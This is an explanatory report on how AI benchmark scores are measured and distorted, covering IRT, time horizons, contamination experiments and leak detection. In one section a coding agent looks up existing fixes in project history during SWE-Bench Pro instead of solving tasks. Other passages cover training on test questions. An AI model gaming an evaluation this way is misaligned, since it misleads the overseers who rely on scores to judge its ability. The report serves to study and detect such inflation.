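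Models much stronger than those used for fitting are a more serious problem. If none of the fitting models solved a question, the data can't show whether it is slightly or vastly beyond them. Hofmann and colleagues note that all such questions get effectively the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test quickly gives a new record-setting model these questions, where the fitted values are least useful. The remedy is to refit with newer models, but there are few at the frontier.

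Leaks also make fitted difficulties wrong. Suppose a quarter of the questions at every level of difficulty leak after the fitting, and a new model always gets those right. On a fixed set of questions whose difficulty matches its true ability, with all discriminations equal to 1, the model would score 62.5% instead of 50%, and its estimated ability would be 0.51 units too high. An adaptive test would follow the extra right answers with harder questions, but a quarter of those would also have leaked, so the estimate would settle 0.69 units too high. If the leak came before the fitting, the questions would look easier than they are, and the estimate for a model that had never seen them would be too low.

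A subset of questions that predicts the full benchmark score exactly still has the benchmark's faults. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 points as a measure of performance on similar questions. If 50 chosen questions reproduced that score exactly, the standard error would still be 2.8 points. If contamination had raised the full score by 10 points, the subset's estimate would also be 10 points too high.

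IRT also needs results from many models on the same questions. Such results are easiest to find for old public benchmarks, which are also the most likely to be contaminated. A company with 50 newly written questions has no such data, and collecting it for unpublished questions is possible but expensive. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) fitted IRT to 820 new problems that Meta had kept private until then. Each problem took about 11 hours of human work, and the fit used more than a million graded answers from 53 combinations of models and settings.

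IRT can also compare models that have answered different questions, as the *GIM* results show. GPT-5.4 failed to return a usable answer 2.3% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, which pulled its average score below that of the next setting down. IRT treated the failures as missing data and ranked the highest setting first. This is fair if the infrastructure caused the failures, but if the model ran out of room because the problems were hard, excluding them overstates its ability.

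Patel and colleagues report 95% intervals of about ±0.05 on a scale where the models span roughly three units. The intervals are probably too narrow, because five AI judges graded each answer and the standard error formula treats their grades as independent, although the judges largely agreed. If they had agreed completely, the intervals would need to be more than twice as wide.

### What NIST's mixed models add

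NIST's distinction between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on similar questions comes from report AI 800-3. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend generalized linear mixed models, a close relative of IRT. In its simplest form, such a model is

log( P / (1 − P) ) = model's ability − question's difficulty

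This is the IRT formula with every discrimination set to 1. A mixed model also treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a wider population, usually with a normal distribution. Once evaluators have estimated that distribution, they can calculate how an AI model would do on questions that are not in the test.

The researchers fitted these statistical models to the results of 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). On GPQA-Diamond, the estimates of accuracy on similar questions were close to those from ordinary averages but had narrower confidence intervals. Both methods used the same answers, so the extra precision came from the added assumptions. NIST says the method works when the statistical model is "well specified". If the true spread of difficulties differs a lot from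 the assumed one, the narrow interval may be wrong. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data.

The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and one about judging logical arguments. On the table task, they answered each question more consistently, but their scores varied more from question to question. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore spend more of it on new questions for the table task, while reruns would help relatively more with the logic task.

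Fitted difficulties can also differ from what a benchmark's builders expected. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, but the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A builder would therefore gain little by using those labels to pick a well-matched subset.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

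The same curve can link whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced the question's difficulty with the benchmark's difficulty, D, and the chance of a right answer with the benchmark score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and α is how quickly scores on a benchmark rise with capability. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible combinations, but two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that share tests with both. GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65, and the leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

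A scale like this can track progress after individual benchmarks saturate, and averaging over many tests reduces the influence of any one small test. However, the fit gives every score the same weight, whether it comes from a few dozen questions or thousands. Each model's error bars show how far its estimate can move before the fit gets 5% worse, so they are not confidence intervals for sampling error.

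The scale also assumes that one number can describe a model. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The researchers think the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks that almost no model can do. If many benchmarks are contaminated or contain errors, the combined scale will reflect those problems.

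Epoch AI now publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's progress on this index since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before, with an interval for the speedup of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Changes of pace are hard to detect on such a scale. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

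Ranking high on the index also doesn't guarantee that a model will do a particular job well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the index's top two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Why METR's time horizons are so uncertain

METR fits a similar curve for each AI model, with human working time in place of a fitted difficulty:

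log( P / (1 − P) ) = α − β log₂(t)

where t is the human time and α and β describe the AI model. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which P is one half, which is 2^(α/β). Human times give the scale a unit that readers understand, and METR can add a new task without first collecting results from many AI models.

The drawback is that human time is an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks with IRT and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper's estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's straight-line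 version did.

For the strongest models, the main problem is a shortage of long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Success on many shorter tasks can rule out a very short horizon, but ruling out a very long one requires failures on long tasks, and METR's suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

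A model with a 12-hour horizon will almost certainly complete a 10-minute task, so the task gives little information about the model's ability, like the question that was three units too easy. Rerunning tasks also adds little. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. For tasks in those two groups, six attempts give almost the same information as one.

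With so few informative tasks, small changes can move the estimate a long way. *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the models it discusses, so one or two more successes would have raised a model's horizon noticeably. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a more extreme example, using different tasks that the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The first estimate was 150 minutes, but adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming the model failed them all, cut it to about 19 minutes.

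METR's intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty in the human times. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included it in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the intervals became 14% wider. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, partly because an error that lengthens every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect it.

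METR added longer tasks to its suite in November 2026, and GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, according to a report in The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Months earlier, METR had given Claude Opus 4.6 an interval that included 40 hours, so the old suite could not have ruled out that Opus 4.6 was already at that level.

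## Experiments on how exposure to test questions raises scores

The calculations so far have assumed that a model always answers leaked questions correctly. But models forget much of their training data, so exposure to a question may help a lot or not at all.

Researchers measure how much exposure to test questions raises scores in two main ways. One is to add test questions to a model's training data and measure how much better the model does on them, which gives direct evidence that exposure causes the gain. The other is to alter the test questions, or write new ones by the same method, and see whether scores fall. This second approach works with any released model, including those whose training data is secret, but scores can fall for reasons other than contamination.

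### Planting questions in the training data

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU. Some groups of questions appeared 4 times in the training data, others 12 or up to 144 times, and a group of 10,000 questions never appeared. Every group had the same mix of benchmarks, so the gap between a model's accuracy on questions that were in its training data and those that weren't measures the effect of exposure.

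The researchers first removed near-duplicate questions, which benchmarks often contain, because planting one could help a model answer a held-out question that was almost the same. The filtering seems to have worked, since a model that got over 97% of its planted questions right scored 42.2% on the held-out ones, about the same as the 41.9% of a model that had seen no planted questions.

The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, which is roughly the ratio that produces the best model from a fixed amount of computing, according to the Chinchilla scaling law.

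| Model size | Questions never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

Four copies of a question in the training data raised accuracy on it by 6 points in the smallest model and 16 in the largest. The larger models were also trained on more text, but when all the models were trained on the same 7 billion tokens, the effect of four copies still ranged from 5 to 20 points. A single copy is harder to study because, in preliminary trials, it often changed accuracy by only one or two points, which was within the margin of error.

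These gains apply only to the leaked questions. If a quarter of a test leaked and a model gained 16 points on that quarter, its total score would rise by 4 points.

Models need far more exposure to test questions before their scores rise when they have to write out a solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) planted up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems, in the training data of models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. Scores stayed close to those of models trained without the test when there were 10 copies or fewer, but jumped to near the maximum with about 100. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of its training data, much more than accidental leaks are likely to produce.

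A faint memory of the right option can be enough to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, but a memorized solution helps only if the model can reproduce it without straying from it. Long solutions are therefore harder to recall, as are solutions generated at a high temperature. For models trained on 1,000 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of up to 40, to about the level of uncontaminated models.

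### How later training erases the gain

Bordt and colleagues also planted questions during only one stretch of a small model's training, then continued with new text that didn't contain them. After another 100 tokens per parameter, the model did no better on the planted questions than on the others, even when it had seen the planted ones 144 times. When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, some of the effect remained.

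The same thing happened in OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained copy and added the questions from four benchmarks to its training data, four times each. Scores rose by 17 points on average. After they resumed normal training for 13% of the remaining time, 87% of the gain disappeared. The gain that remained was not significant on two of the benchmarks and was about 2 points on the other two.

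A later experiment spread the planted questions across a much longer training run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 on 210 billion tokens, or about 140 tokens per parameter. Four copies raised accuracy by about 1 point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. In the earlier experiment, a model of nearly the same size had gained 16 and 43 points. The two models also differ in design and training text, so longer training may not fully explain the smaller gains.

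Exposure near the end of training has less time to fade. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model that the researchers trained further in three ways:

| Further training | Average on six tests | 2025 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5% | 21.7% |
| 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six tests | 53.3% | 40.0% |
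| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2% | 60.0% |

The contaminated model gained the equivalent of five and a half questions on the AIME, more than the gap between the two models in the opening example. But it still got most of the exam wrong, even though it had seen every problem three times. The model with the most clean training scored highest on average, so a high score or large improvement is not by itself a sign of contamination.

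*Gaperon* (2025) describes a French and English model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers deliberately trained one version on benchmark questions, which made up as much as 75% of the text in the last stage of training. The gains in score shrank as they added more questions. The contaminated version caught up with leading models on benchmarks but didn't pull far ahead of them.

### Reworded questions

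Developers often try to prevent contamination by deleting training text that overlaps word for word with a test. Yang and colleagues showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) that this method misses reworded questions. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on reworded test questions and raised its scores on several benchmarks to about the level of GPT-4, then the leading model.

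*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) also reports that training on reworded questions raised scores on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, by up to 22 points, while scores on a control benchmark stayed flat. In another trial, training on a realistic number of reworded questions also raised scores on other questions from the same benchmark, so the models must have learned something about the style of the test as well as particular answers.

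Schaeffer and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. Their contaminated models scored almost zero on MATH when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. But these models trained on the exact text and then took a reworded test, whereas Yang's model trained on reworded text and took the original test. The MATH models were also so small that even the uncontaminated ones scored almost zero, so they had no mathematical ability to rely on when the wording changed. Bordt and colleagues left reworded questions out of their experiments because models this small might not make use of them, and the results would then understate the danger.

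Training on one test can also improve scores on another. Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained a model on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and its accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge rose by 6.2 points. In the 2026 experiments on reworded questions, training on duplicates from MBPP, a set of short Python problems, also raised scores on HumanEval. Some of this is ordinary learning, since a model that practices on one programming test may get better at programming, even if its score on that test overstates the improvement.

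### Why the results may not carry over to frontier models

The largest model that either Bordt team trained from scratch had 2.7 billion parameters. Frontier models have far more parameters, which increases the effect of contamination, but they are usually trained on much more text per parameter, which reduces it. When Bordt and colleagues increased parameters and training text together in line with the Chinchilla ratio, they found no clear trend in the effect of contamination.

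They also estimated forgetting in larger models from weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks the contribution of earlier updates. By this estimate, Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data and OLMo-7B the first 40%. The estimate is indirect, since nobody added test questions to Llama 3's training data and measured the effect on its scores. It also doesn't show how much Llama 3 retained from the other 90%.

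Bordt and colleagues searched 100 billion tokens of web text and found that most of their benchmark questions had no significant overlap with it. The questions that did overlap heavily usually had fewer than ten such matches. These counts are closer to the experiments with 4 or 12 copies than to those with 144, but a search for matching text would miss most reworded versions.

Developers often save worked problems and other carefully chosen material for the last stages of training. If that material includes test questions, there may be too little later training to erase their effect. The evidence on forgetting therefore makes a few copies early in training less worrying, but we can conclude little from it about a test that leaks into the final stages.

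### Answers that agents look up during a test

A coding agent may find an answer during the test that it never saw in training. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, found that on SWE-Bench Pro, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the existing fix rather than working one out in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor sealed each project's version history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

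The tasks stayed the same, so harder questions can't explain these drops. But losing internet access could explain part of them if agents had also used it legitimately, such as to read documentation.

Opus had retrieved fixes for about 55% of all the tasks, but its score fell only 14 points when Cursor blocked access, so it could apparently have solved most of those tasks without the fixes. The share of questions a model has seen is therefore a poor measure of how much its score is inflated.

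### New tests written to an old recipe

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) describes the best-known early attempt to replace a public test. Recht and colleagues collected new test images, following the original instructions for building ImageNet as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images. Overfitting was an obvious possible explanation, because researchers had been tuning models on the old test for years.

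But the models stayed in almost the same order, and gains on the old test came with even larger gains on the new one. If developers had only been tuning their models to the old images, later gains should have shrunk or vanished on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the new images were selected, and correcting for it left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

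In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested language models for overfitting with GSM1k, a set of roughly 1,200 new school mathematics problems written in the style of the public GSM8K. They matched the two sets on measures such as human solve rate and number of solution steps. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites a drop of up to 13% from this work, with Mistral's models among those affected, but a revised version of the GSM1k paper puts the largest drop at 8%. The leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the GSM8K problems tended to lose more on the new ones, which suggests that some had partly memorized GSM8K.

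GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024), whose templates Qiu used to study questions with a common source, changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. Scores generally fell when only the numbers changed. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer cut some models' scores by as much as 65%. Changing the numbers is a reasonable check for memorized answers, provided it doesn't make the arithmetic harder. Adding the clause is a much weaker check, because it could just as easily confuse a model that had never seen the original problem.

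### Altered coding tasks in 2026

MaxxBench (Lo and Lo, October 2026) applies this approach to coding agents, starting from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's builders wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects the tasks concern, which limits contamination. Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the solutions and grading tests to match. Many agents scored much lower on the altered tasks.

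Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, repeated the comparison with two models in a single evaluation setup. They averaged four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

Qin and colleagues suggest that frontier models may be overfitting to specific benchmarks. They distinguish "benchleaking", where test questions enter the training data, from "benchmaxxing", where a developer trains a model on similar problems or tunes it to a test's format without using the questions themselves. They treat the MaxxBench drops as signs of benchmaxxing.

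The 89 tasks may be too few to establish a drop. Kimi's original score has a standard error of at most √(0.838 × 0.162 / 89), or 3.9 points, and its altered score has a standard error of at most √(0.68 × 0.32 / 89), or 4.9 points. The errors are smaller if results vary between attempts, because each score averages several attempts.

If results on the two versions of a task were uncorrelated, the standard error of the drop would be √(3.9² + 4.9²), or 6.3 points, and the 95% interval for Kimi's drop would be 3 to 28 points. But a model that solves the original task is probably more likely to solve the altered one, which would narrow the interval. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be 7 to 25 points. For DeepSeek, the interval would be 0 to 27 points with no correlation and 4 to 23 with a correlation of 0.5.

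Bad luck in the choice of tasks is therefore unlikely to explain Kimi's drop, and the same is probably true of DeepSeek's. But the true drops could be half as large as the measured ones. The results also don't show that Kimi overfitted more than DeepSeek, since the 2.5-point difference between their drops is much smaller than the error in either.

### What else can make scores fall

A real drop may occur only because the altered tasks are harder, not because of memory or tuning. The curve that Ho and colleagues used for whole benchmarks allows a rough check of this explanation. If the alterations raised the difficulty by 0.76 units on that scale, with a slope of 1, DeepSeek would fall about 16 points, from 75.8% to 59%, and Kimi about 13 points, from 83.8% to 71%. The measured drops were 13 points for DeepSeek and 16 for Kimi. Given the sampling error, a single increase in difficulty would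 fit both results without any overfitting.

An extra requirement gives an agent one more way to fail, and a change to one part of a program can conflict with another part. New grading tests may also contain mistakes that reject correct solutions. Each explanation calls for a different control:

| Possible cause of the drop | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| The model memorized answers | See whether its wrong answers match the old answer key or follow the old requirements |
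| The developer tuned the model to the test's style or format | Give it the same problems in another format, and problems of similar difficulty by other authors |
| The new questions are harder | Give both versions to people, or to models that cannot have seen the original |
| The new questions or their grading are faulty | Have experts review the failures without knowing which model produced them |
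| Chance in the choice of questions | Use more questions and publish the result of each one |

Checking an agent's wrong answers takes little effort and can help show whether it memorized the original task. If an altered task requires lowercase filenames and the agent keeps using the old names, it may be reproducing a memorized solution. If it uses lowercase names but breaks another part of the program, the change may just have made the task harder. An agent could also use the old names because it missed the new requirement, so the check needs a comparison with agents that have never seen the original task.

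A control model lets researchers subtract the effect of difficulty. If a model that could not have seen the old test scores 10 points lower on the new one, and the tested model scores 16 points lower, only the extra 6 points need another explanation. Balunovic and colleagues used human contestants as the control when they compared the 2024 and 2025 AIME. A weak model can be a poor control, however, because a slight increase in difficulty may affect weak and strong models differently.

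Subtracting one drop from another also combines their errors. With 89 tasks and a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions, each drop in the MaxxBench rerun has a standard error of 4.5 to 5 points. If the two models' drops are otherwise unrelated, the difference between them has a standard error of about 6.6 points. By the power formula, one model's score would have to drop about 19 points more than the other's for the test to detect the difference reliably. A study of this size would therefore usually miss moderate overfitting, even with a perfect control model.

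*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* recommends a different control, reporting a second benchmark from the same field alongside the main one. The model should already score well above chance on the second benchmark, so that a real improvement can show up in its score. If training raises the score on the main benchmark but not on the second, the model has probably learned something specific to the main one. If both scores rise, the model may have become more capable, or the benchmarks may be so similar that contamination helped on both, as happened with ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge.

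The size of the new test also matters. Suppose a model scores 80% on 500 public questions and a team writes 50 new ones to check for contamination. The standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so a drop of 10 points would not be statistically significant. Detecting a true drop of 10 points with 80% power takes about 220 new questions.

Test builders can avoid much of the uncertainty about difficulty by writing 400 questions at once and publishing 200 chosen at random, so that the two halves differ in difficulty only by chance. Tuning to the general style of the test should help equally on both halves, so a later gap between them suggests exposure to the published questions themselves. For a model that scores about 80%, the gap would still have a margin of error of about ±8 points.

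## Evidence of test questions in released models

In the planting experiments, researchers knew which test questions each model had seen. Outsiders rarely know this about a released model, because few developers publish their training data.

Developers sometimes disclose that they trained a model on test questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrected an earlier statement that Anthropic had trained the model only on the public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic had also used the public test puzzles. It replaced a chart of public-set scores with scores from the semi-private set, which it had not used in training. Without such a disclosure, researchers have to look for traces of the test questions in the training data, if they can get it, or in the model's output.

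### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for text from the test. A program cuts each question into overlapping runs of n tokens, called n-grams, and flags the question if any run also appears in the training data. Earlier studies used runs of 13 tokens. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) used runs as short as 6, which catches more leaks but also raises more false alarms, because six tokens can be a common phrase such as "which of the following is the".

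OpenAI checked GPT-4 differently, as *SciLitLLM* (2024) explains. It took three random 50-character snippets from each question and flagged the question if any of them appeared in the training data. Suppose half of a question's text is a famous quotation. The chance that at least one snippet lands in the quotation is about 1 − (1/2)³, or 88%, so the check would probably flag the question even if it had never leaked. This may partly explain why the check flagged 73% of the questions on an American history exam, yet GPT-4's score hardly changed when OpenAI left those questions out.

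Overlap checks also miss leaked questions that have been reworded, as Yang and colleagues showed with Llama 2, and they can miss even exact copies. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which Jiang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on text from four test sets, then found that the overlap method used for Llama 2 did not detect the contaminated questions effectively.

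Some matches are hard to classify. HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely ending to an everyday scene, takes part of its text from the how-to site WikiHow. *Gaperon* points out that a model can therefore be trained on the source of a question even if nobody copied the benchmark into its training data.

*Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) collected 432 reports of contamination, 317 of them involving test questions. It included any level of contamination above 0%, so a report of one leaked question counts the same as a report of a complete leak.

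### The reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026, readers found reworded test questions in the published training dataset of Soofi S, an open German and English model from a German research consortium. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the consortium had meant to include only reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks. GPQA has only test questions, and the hosting site Hugging Face labels them all "train" by default. The consortium's software selected questions by label, so it included GPQA test questions, some of them from GPQA-Diamond, in English and in machine-translated German.

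Nobody on the team had noticed a problem during training. The model's GPQA-Diamond score rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain of 22 questions out of 198, but it rose gradually and other scores were improving too. That also makes it impossible to tell from the rise how many of the 22 additional correct answers came from the leak.

Soofi S originally beat Nemotron 3 Nano, a model with the same architecture, by 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond. That lead would have been statistically significant in a paired comparison even if the two models had disagreed on 40% of the questions. A significance test can rule out luck, but it can't rule out that a model remembered the answers.

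The consortium removed GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages of all the models it had compared. The models' ranking did not change. It also began automatically checking its training data for test questions. If that check relies on matching text, it could still miss reworded questions like these.

### Clues in a model's probabilities

When the training data is secret, researchers can examine the model instead. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text of T tokens is

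loss = −(1/T) × Σ log(probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

The better a model has memorized a text, the lower its loss on that text. With a loss of 0.1 per token, a model would write out a 50-token question word for word about once in 150 attempts, because e^(−50 × 0.1) is about 0.007. With a loss of 2, it would practically never do so.

An unusually low loss on a test is a reason to suspect contamination, but *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* notes that it doesn't have to mean memorization. Simple sentences and stock phrases also have a low loss. To judge whether a loss is unusual, a researcher needs to compare it with the loss on similar questions that the model can't have seen. If those questions are newer or were written by other people, a difference in loss may reflect their dates or style.

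A membership test is a method for deciding whether a model was trained on a particular text. Even a fairly good one can be wrong about most of the questions it flags. Suppose 10 questions in a 200-question benchmark leaked, and a membership test flags 80% of leaked questions and 10% of clean ones. It will flag about 8 leaked questions and 19 clean ones, so about 70% of the flagged questions will be clean. Averages over a whole benchmark are more useful. The GSM1k study, for example, used them to find evidence that some models had partly memorized GSM8K.

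In 2023, Oren and colleagues proposed a test for contamination with a known rate of false alarms. If a benchmark's questions have no natural order, a model that was not trained on the benchmark is no more likely to assign the highest probability to the published order than to any other. The researcher shuffles the questions many times and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each order. If the published order has a higher probability than all of 999 shuffles, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

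The calculation fails if the questions are in a meaningful order. AIME problems generally get harder from first to last, so a model might assign the published order a higher probability even if it wasn't trained on the exam. The method can also miss a leak if the training data contained only a few of the questions, or had them in a different order.

Another approach is to give the model the first half of a question and check whether it generates the second half exactly. A match may mean that the model memorized the question, but the first half also makes the rest easier to predict. Qin and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for questions that the model generated without being given any part of them.

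### Base models that recite other test questions

Qin and colleagues tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, as in an ordinary evaluation. Testers normally cut off the output once the model has answered, but the researchers let it keep writing up to a length limit and compared the extra text with the other questions in the same test.

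Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered one question from OpenBookQA, a set of 500 elementary science questions, then wrote out 15 more in the order of the test set. Of these, 14 matched the originals completely. On HumanEval, it continued with the next four problems and their solutions, including the original's misspelling "examble".

A question counted as leaked only if the output contained the entire question, any options or passage that went with it, and the reference answer, all in the same item. Capitalization and spacing could differ, but a paraphrase wasn't a match. For programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program didn't count.

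They applied this rule to 20 benchmarks. The table shows six of them, with averages over all 20.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base | Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval questions recited | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
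| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Average score | 78.0% | 79.9% | 80.0% | 85.2% |
| Average with recited questions marked wrong | 76.5% | 78.6% | 75.0% | 68.6% |

The WinoGrande matches are probably false alarms. The test pairs sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers. A model given one sentence can work out the other, and all four models did so at about the same rate. On most other tests, a model is far less likely to guess an entire question, its options and its answer.

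A low rate doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated. HumanEval+ has the same 164 questions as HumanEval but its own reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced the text of 98.8% of HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% met the strict rule, because the other outputs lacked the HumanEval+ version of the solution. Outputs on MMLU had less room for further questions because they ended after 256 tokens, compared with 1,024 on OpenBookQA. Reworded questions like those in the Soofi S data would not match at all. A finished assistant has also learned to stop after its answer, so it may never start reciting test questions.

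Recitation is strong evidence that the test was in the training data, but it doesn't show whether the developer added it deliberately or collected a copy from the web. Four models from four companies are also too few to establish a trend, although the paper's title suggests one.

### How much of a score depends on recited questions

The last row of the table shows Qin and colleagues' Anti-Hack score, which marks every recited question wrong and keeps the total number of questions the same. On this score, ERNIE fell from first place to last.

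The adjustment is deliberately harsh because it assumes that the model would have failed every recited question without the leak. It lowers ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%, although DeepSeek's model solved 76% of the same test while reciting few of its questions. A more generous estimate uses ERNIE's accuracy on the questions it didn't recite, which can be calculated from the published totals.

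| Test | ERNIE's original score | Recited questions marked wrong | Accuracy on unrecited questions | Other three models' original scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100% | 3.7% | 6 of 6 | 76% to 99% |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% | 88% to 96% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% | 72% to 85% |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50% | 48% to 51% |

ERNIE's results on GPQA-Main, a 448-question set that includes GPQA-Diamond, show the clearest sign of inflation. ERNIE answered 76% of the 155 recited questions correctly, but only 50% of the other 293. The 26-point gap has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On the unrecited questions, ERNIE did about as well as the other models on the whole test, so the leak could account for its entire lead. On OpenBookQA and GSM8K, ERNIE was nearly as accurate on the unrecited questions as on the recited ones,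 so the leaks may have added only a few points.

Applying this method to all 20 benchmarks lowers ERNIE's average by only about one point, to roughly 84%, and leaves it in first place. The adjusted average is probably still too high, because some questions that ERNIE did not recite must have leaked too. The method also assumes that the recited questions were no easier than the rest. The other models' results on the same 155 GPQA questions would test that assumption.

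ERNIE's average without the leaks could therefore lie almost anywhere between 69% and 84%, a range that includes the adjusted averages of all three competitors. It could even be below 69%, because the adjustment still gives credit for leaked questions that the strict rule missed. When the researchers counted a question as leaked if the model reproduced only its text, ERNIE's average fell to 60.9%. False alarms, in contrast, make the adjusted averages too low. WinoGrande accounts for about a third of the 1.5 points that DeepSeek's model lost.

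### Hidden grading rules

Terminal-Bench grades coding agents with tests that the agents can't see. If an agent states a rule that appears only in those tests, it may have learned the rule in training.

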